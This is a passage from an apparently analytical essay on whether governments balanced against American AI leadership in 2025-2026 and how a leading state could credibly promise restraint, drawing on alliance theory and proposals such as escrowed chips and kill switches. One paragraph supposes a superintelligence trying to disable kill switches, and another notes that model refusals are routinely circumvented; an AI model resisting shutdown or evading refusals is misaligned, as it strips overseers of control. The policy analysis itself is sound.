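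Under the proposed rules, countries would receive access in proportion to what they contribute, which would discourage them from leaving the work to others. A large majority could approve major spending, so no single member could hold out for special concessions. The proposal is modeled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from airlines. It is meant to avoid the failure of Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American companies.

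Money is the largest obstacle. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits that existing European and national schemes could supply only tens of billions. Public purchasing could fill part of the gap. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1 percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for gigafactories.

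A joint project to match the best American models would be harder still. Reed (2026) interviewed the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht, who puts its cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. Leicht favours the idea but thinks it probably will not happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture exposed to American coercion.

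### Defence, tariffs and Greenland

Europe has moved faster on weapons than on AI models. In May 2025, the EU created a €150 billion loan fund for joint arms purchases, which generally limits components from outside Europe to 35 percent by value. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. These steps reduce dependence on the United States, but their main purpose is to balance against Russia by preparing for an attack that American forces might not help to stop.

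Tariffs at first brought allies closer rather than driving them away. In July 2025, the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports, partly to avoid a higher one. In a joint statement that August, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The EU wanted to depend less on American technology, but because it relied on American protection and trade, pressure led it to promise to buy more.

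In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that had sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland, which he wanted the United States to acquire. The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament suspended work on the trade deal. In the same week, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. Trump dropped the threat after four days. American share prices had also fallen sharply, so European resistance may not have been the decisive reason.

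The response to the Greenland crisis was the closest American allies came to external balancing in these two years. They were reacting to a threat against one member's territory, and AI had almost nothing to do with it, but the dispute affected how they saw American technology afterwards. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht warns that a country without economic leverage could do little if a dominant power wanted its land, a military base or a resource. His warning came five months after the crisis, which had given European readers a recent example.

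We cannot cleanly separate these grievances from the effects of AI. According to Nolan, German, French and Dutch authorities were already removing Microsoft products from parts of their public sector before the cut-off, and unease about American technology had grown since Trump returned to office. The EU's June package also preceded the cut-off. The cut-off made an existing worry more concrete, but the commitments since then are smaller than one might expect from the reaction in June.

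### How close this came to a counter-coalition

The table lists the main acts in order, with the category that fits each one best:

| Date | Act | Category | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | China restricts rare-earth exports | Soft balancing | Trade restrictions, mostly suspended a month later |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | About two dozen countries join Pax Silica | Bandwagoning or hedging | Non-binding declaration |
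| January 2026 | European countries resist Trump over Greenland | Between soft and external balancing | A few soldiers and planned tariffs |
| June 2026 | European Commission proposes sovereignty laws | Hedging | None until the laws pass |
| July 2026 | China and at least 35 other countries sign up to WAICO | Soft balancing by China, hedging by many others | Founding agreement |
| July 2026 | EU invites bids for gigafactories | Hedging | Up to €10 billion of public money |
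| November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | None of these | Voluntary promises |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an attempt to make AI safer and does little to restrain American power. It could look like a middle-power response to the two blocs, since France and Canada signed it on 9 November and the United States and China did not, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

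By early December 2026, no counter-coalition had formed against American AI. China was balancing internally by building its own models and chips, and diplomatically through WAICO. Russia had joined WAICO, but no member had promised to defend another or to join in building a leading model. The countries that could add the most to China's strength, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, were working with the United States.

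This is weak evidence about what would happen if the United States came close to a decisive strategic advantage. American AI had not yet put any major power's survival at risk, and Washington lifted the June restrictions before other governments had gone long without the models. A permanent cut-off, or a clear threat to nuclear forces, could produce a very different response.

The period is better evidence of how quickly governments can respond. China restricted rare-earth exports within ten days of an American rule, and European governments prepared their response over Greenland in less than a week. Both used tools they already had. Projects that require new capacity are taking far longer. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and does not expect the first to operate until about the middle of 2028, some 40 months later. Noetra plans its first major model for around the 2028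 fiscal year. If a leader in AI needed two years to consolidate its position, these projects would finish too late to affect the outcome. Its rivals would have to rely on what they already controlled, such as minerals, chip components and existing weapons.

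## Whether restraint and legitimacy keep coalitions from forming

No coalition had formed against American AI by December 2026, possibly because most governments did not expect the United States to use AI against them. If so, a leading state could delay or avoid a coalition by giving other states less to fear.

### Threat as well as power

The American political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states ally against the most threatening state, which may not be the strongest. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), he argued that threat depends on a state's power, proximity, offensive capability and what others believe about its intentions.

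This theory can explain why some coalitions have been much stronger than their opponents. At the start of the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States joined and Russia left, the coalition's share was 51.7 percent. In 1950, the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet most industrial countries sided with the United States. If countries combined against the strongest state because of its power alone, they should have joined the Soviet Union.

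Walt tested the theory on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In 1946, Soviet troops were occupying northern Iran, where Moscow supported two breakaway republics. The Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation, bringing three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet. When that failed, he dismissed them and set out to retake the north. The United States had promised little and advised him to rely on the United Nations. Walt argues that Iran resisted because the Soviet Union was close and aggressive, although some historians think the American ambassador's private encouragement was crucial.

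A government judging the threat from an AI leader can rely less on proximity and offensive capability, because software works at any distance and the same model can serve attack or defence. Its judgement therefore depends heavily on how it perceives the leader's intentions, which are the hardest factor to observe and the quickest to change.

### Binding the leader through institutions

A leading state can try to make its good intentions last by giving up some of its freedom to act. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) observes that the winner of a major war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. To build such an order, it has to overcome their fear that it will dominate or abandon them.

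The United States took this course between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and its Asian alliances. In Ikenberry's account, such institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution lets the loser of an election accept defeat because the winner cannot abolish the next one. The United States accepted some limits on its power, and in exchange its partners committed themselves to arrangements that favoured it. American democracy made the bargain more believable, because foreign governments could follow the country's debates and try to influence them.

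Ikenberry also thinks these institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO in 1990, because they made Western states less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. That would be a rare example of institutions reassuring a declining rival as well as allies. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, which would have protected it if the reassurance had proved false.

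Reich and Lebow (2017), in *Influence and Hegemony*, reject much of this account. They argue that American hegemony was brief, that Washington often threatened the order it claimed to uphold, and that Europe and China now do much to maintain it. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, object instead that institutions reflect the distribution of power and will change when it does. Western Europe feared the Soviet army in 1949, so it might have accepted American leadership on much worse terms. NATO's survival after 1991 is better evidence for Ikenberry, but realists can answer that the American lead was too large for anyone to challenge.

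The same bargain would be harder to strike over AI. A leader accepts limits now so that the order will still favour it when its advantage shrinks. A government that expects its lead in AI to become permanent does not have this reason to accept limits. The bargain therefore appeals most to a leader that doubts it can make its lead permanent.

### Whether legitimacy is more than power

States may follow a leader because they fear punishment, because they benefit, or because they believe they ought to. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* uses "legitimacy" only for the last motive. Each motive should produce different behaviour. States that obey out of fear will cheat when they are not being watched, so the leader has to spend heavily on surveillance. States that obey for the benefits will leave when they get a better offer. States that accept a rule as legitimate follow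 it from habit, which saves the leader most of the cost of enforcement.

Seeking legitimacy also constrains the leading state. Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a state with no equal often fails to get its way. Part of her answer is that only others can grant legitimacy, so the leader has to give them some influence over what it does. If the leader works through institutions, they develop rules it cannot fully control, and it looks hypocritical when it breaks them. A little hypocrisy can be useful, as when Bismarck justified a war by a treaty he soon disregarded, but too much destroys the legitimacy the leader was trying to build.

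Realists reply that legitimacy follows power. Strong states can reward those who praise them and influence what the next generation of foreign officials learns, so belief in their right to lead may last only as long as their strength. Hurd accepts that many legitimate relationships began with coercion, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy. But he argues that people who have come to believe in a rule behave differently from people who obey it only out of fear. The clearest test would come when a leader can no longer punish or reward others. If they still follow its rules, the realists are wrong.

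Few cases offer such a clean test. Hurd considers five methods of detecting legitimacy:

- count how often states comply
- examine the reasons they give for complying
- examine their excuses when they do not
- see whether others defend an institution under threat
- work out whether fear and self-interest could explain the behaviour without it

Hurd concludes that none of them can strictly prove or disprove the presence of legitimacy. A signature on the Pax Silica declaration, for example, could reflect belief in American leadership, a wish for chips or fear of exclusion. Cabinet papers written before the decision would be better evidence, but governments usually keep these secret for decades. Hurd adds that fear and self-interest are hard to prove for the same reason, so the difficulty does not justify assuming that power explains everything.

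### China and its neighbours

The best-known example of states accepting a stronger one comes from East Asia. In the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*, the political scientist David Kang summarises his research on how Korea, Vietnam and, less consistently, Japan accepted a lower rank than China between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. They sent missions with symbolic gifts, and the Chinese emperor formally recognised their rulers. In return, they ran their own affairs.

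These countries could fight large wars. Japan invaded Korea in 1592 with more than 160,000 soldiers, and over 100,000 Chinese troops eventually helped the Koreans resist. But Kang counts only two wars among the four countries between 1368 and 1841. China fought far more often with the nomads on its northern and western frontiers, who rejected Confucian ideas.

Kang, quoted in USC Dornsife's *Strong China Has Meant Peace in East Asia, Not Conflict*, cites as evidence of China's legitimacy that its neighbours adopted Chinese institutions voluntarily and that there is no sign they mocked China in private. But Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, points out that Chinese dynasties ruled northern Vietnam for most of the period from 111 BCE to the tenth century, and parts of Korea until 313 CE, so Confucian institutions arrived partly by conquest. Hui also adds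 a Chinese invasion of Vietnam in 1788 to Kang's two wars. Kang leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1637 because he counts the Manchus as nomads until they conquered China.

Hui argues that China left its neighbours alone because invading them had proved so costly. The Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam in 1407. Twenty years later, the rebel leader Le Loi controlled everything except Hanoi, and the Ming withdrew their remaining 86,000 soldiers. Le Loi then sent a tribute mission to Beijing, and the court accepted his submission. This allowed the Ming to keep their rank despite their defeat and helped Le Loi avoid another invasion.

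Hui's argument better explains why the wars ended, while Kang's helps explain why the peace took so little effort to maintain. According to ChinaFile's *China's Hegemony*, whether neighbouring rulers accepted or defied China also depended on what would strengthen them at home. Vietnam could safely defer to China because it could also resist. This matters for AI because a leading state whose AI could disarm other states would be asking them to defer without that protection.

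### How a leader could promise not to dominate

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals if its AI might give it a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. The United States would promise not to do this, mainly for its own benefit, because a frightened rival might attack before the United States gained the advantage.

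The government would have to make the promise, even though private companies build the technology, because rivals may not distinguish between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

A promise is more believable if making or breaking it is expensive. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of cost. Suppose an aggressive American government values trampling a rival at 50 more than peace, and the signal costs 60 (these figures are illustrative, not theirs):

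| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from trampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | Lost reputation after a public pledge | 0 | −10 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | −60 | −10 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | −60 | −10 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | 0 | −10 |

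Sunk and instalment costs do not change the decision, because the government loses the 60 either way and still gains 50 by trampling its rival. Willingness to bear such costs can be evidence of sincerity in other disputes, but not in this one, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack and will also bear them to look harmless.

Tied hands and reducible costs can restrain an aggressive government only if the penalty for trampling is at least as large as the gain. They usually don't reveal whether the government making the promise is aggressive, since an aggressive government would make the same promise as a non-aggressive one. An exception is an aggressive government that would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, because it might refuse to make the promise.

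### Larger gains and different leaders

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside what the leader could gain later. If the United States deposited assets worth 5 percent of its present annual output and AI then made its economy ten times as large, the deposit would be only half a percent of its new output. A damaged reputation might also matter less to a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

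The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Elections bring in new leaders, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change the aims of the old ones. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive, *c* the rival's cost of a preventive war and *V* its loss from being trampled. The rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

Suppose a rival would lose 10 units in a war and 100 if the leading state trampled it. The rival can then tolerate up to a 10 percent chance of being trampled. If each new administration in the leading state has a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive, the cumulative risk passes 14 percent after three changes of administration, so the rival attacks.

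The formula assumes that the penalty would not deter the new leaders. A penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive government rivals could plausibly expect would solve both problems, but the shift in power may make such a penalty impossible to find.

Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is very hard to demonstrate if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. It is easier if they are unsure. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance that AI can provide such an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. In the example above, that rival would hold back even if it put the chance of American aggression as high as two-thirds. Modest reassurance might keep its estimate below that level.

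That uncertainty may not last. If both estimates rose to 90 percent as American systems improved, the rival would tolerate only a 12 percent chance of aggression. A promise that worked in 2026 could fail just as the United States came close to gaining the advantage, so it would need to prepare stronger guarantees while weaker ones still worked.

### Restraint in laws and machines

For the near term, Patell and Guest mostly suggest laws and procedures. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, share more information about secret weapons programmes with Congress, and adopt a policy against striking first with AI-derived weapons. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

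Such rules need careful wording. A 2014 war-powers bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not cover a quick strike by autonomous weapons. New limits on AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

Foreclosure guarantees go further and remove the option to dominate. Developers could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed to dominate another country, or that refused to help do so no matter who gave the order. If these guarantees worked and rivals could check them, the power-shift problem would disappear.

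Present methods cannot guarantee either result. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply remove them. Rivals would also have to rule out secret data centres. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could use to build them, or help develop a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation to pass the guarantee to the next, but warn that this could lock in bad principles and make dangerous systems harder to correct.

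They also sketch three mechanisms that are more speculative. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone, so the United States would have to overpower the host and the victim at once. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Automatic degradation would shut down important American systems, such as military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike.

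Both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. The United States might fake an attack to unlock its shields, and a rival might fake an American strike to disable American computers. A simpler restriction, such as a lock that stops a missile from working inside a certain country, would be easier to check.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Under it, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments to enforce it. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

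### Sharing the lead or limiting it

Other proposals would give foreign governments a stake in the leader's AI, or some means of stopping its misuse:

| Proposal | Whom it reassures | Cost to the leader | Whether the leader can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access | Allies and customers | Faster copying and less exclusivity | Yes, within hours |
| Benefit-sharing | Countries that fear poverty more than attack | Money or ownership | Yes, if it makes regular payments; less easily after a transfer of assets |
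| Mutual supply-chain dependence | Countries that make essential components | Exposure to pressure from suppliers | Yes, but it may take years to replace them |
| Joint control | Every government with a working veto | Freedom to act alone | Only by defeating or bypassing the veto |
| Deterrence by a group of states | Members of the group | Exposure to joint retaliation | No, but it can divide the group or build defences |

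Sharing access to AI is the easiest form of restraint for the leading state, because AI companies want foreign customers. Forethought suggests this access might be enough to keep middle powers rich. AI needs factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to produce most of its economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain should go to their customers. This argument is weaker if robots let the leader replace foreign factories and workers.

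The June cut-off showed how quickly the leader can withdraw access. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but the leader then loses control over who uses them. Giving allies access also does little to reassure the main rival, since China would feel less safe if Japan's armed forces had the best American models.

Benefit-sharing has the same limitation. The United States could give other countries cash, medicines or shares in its AI companies. The Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe about $13 billion from 1948, helped bind those countries to the United States, but the Soviet Union saw it as a threat and made its Eastern European allies refuse the money. Such benefits would matter little to a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, and the United States could confiscate the shares because the companies are under its jurisdiction.

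Forethought advises middle powers to rely on mutual dependence, by helping the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to its best AI and military technology. To strengthen their position, they could host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and keep building factories and chips. Forethought advises them not to develop leading models of their own, whereas Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to develop such models together.

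The plan relies on middle powers having a credible alternative to the United States, which Forethought thinks can only be China. If Washington withheld its AI, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to Beijing. The Netherlands might make that threat credibly, but Taiwan could hardly threaten to supply a country that claims its territory, and Japan would be arming the neighbour it fears most.

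Mutual dependence also fades once the leader no longer needs its suppliers. Forethought proposes that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if the United States broke the deal. The switches would have to work even against a superintelligence trying to disable them, and a hostile state might seize them. Middle powers would also insist on a superintelligence that refused to crush them. Forethought concedes that a truly binding version would require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. To verify this arrangement, other countries would have to judge whether humans and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI responsible for keeping the promise.

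Joint control would reassure China more than any of these, provided that China had a veto. Allies have shared control of weapons before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles, which could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Several governments could similarly divide the passwords to an AI system, or spread its chips among their territories. But unlike a missile, an AI system can be copied, and a partner that secretly copied it could run it without asking the others. The leader would also have to share the power it had raced to obtain, which the Baruch Plan would have postponed.

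A group of states could deter the leader without relying on its promises. Members could agree that if the leader attacked any of them, they would cut off its supply of components, sabotage its data centres or, in the extreme case, retaliate with nuclear weapons. Forethought recommends that middle powers preserve their second-strike forces for bargaining, though among the countries it has in mind only Britain and France have any. The others would have to trust Britain and France to risk their own cities, and each member would be tempted to let others respond and take the losses.

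Such a group would be a counter-coalition, but it could limit its aims. Threatening to act against any further American progress in AI would give the United States a reason to secure its lead before the group was ready. If the group instead threatened to act only against an attempt to disarm or conquer a member, the United States could keep its primacy and would have less reason to hurry.
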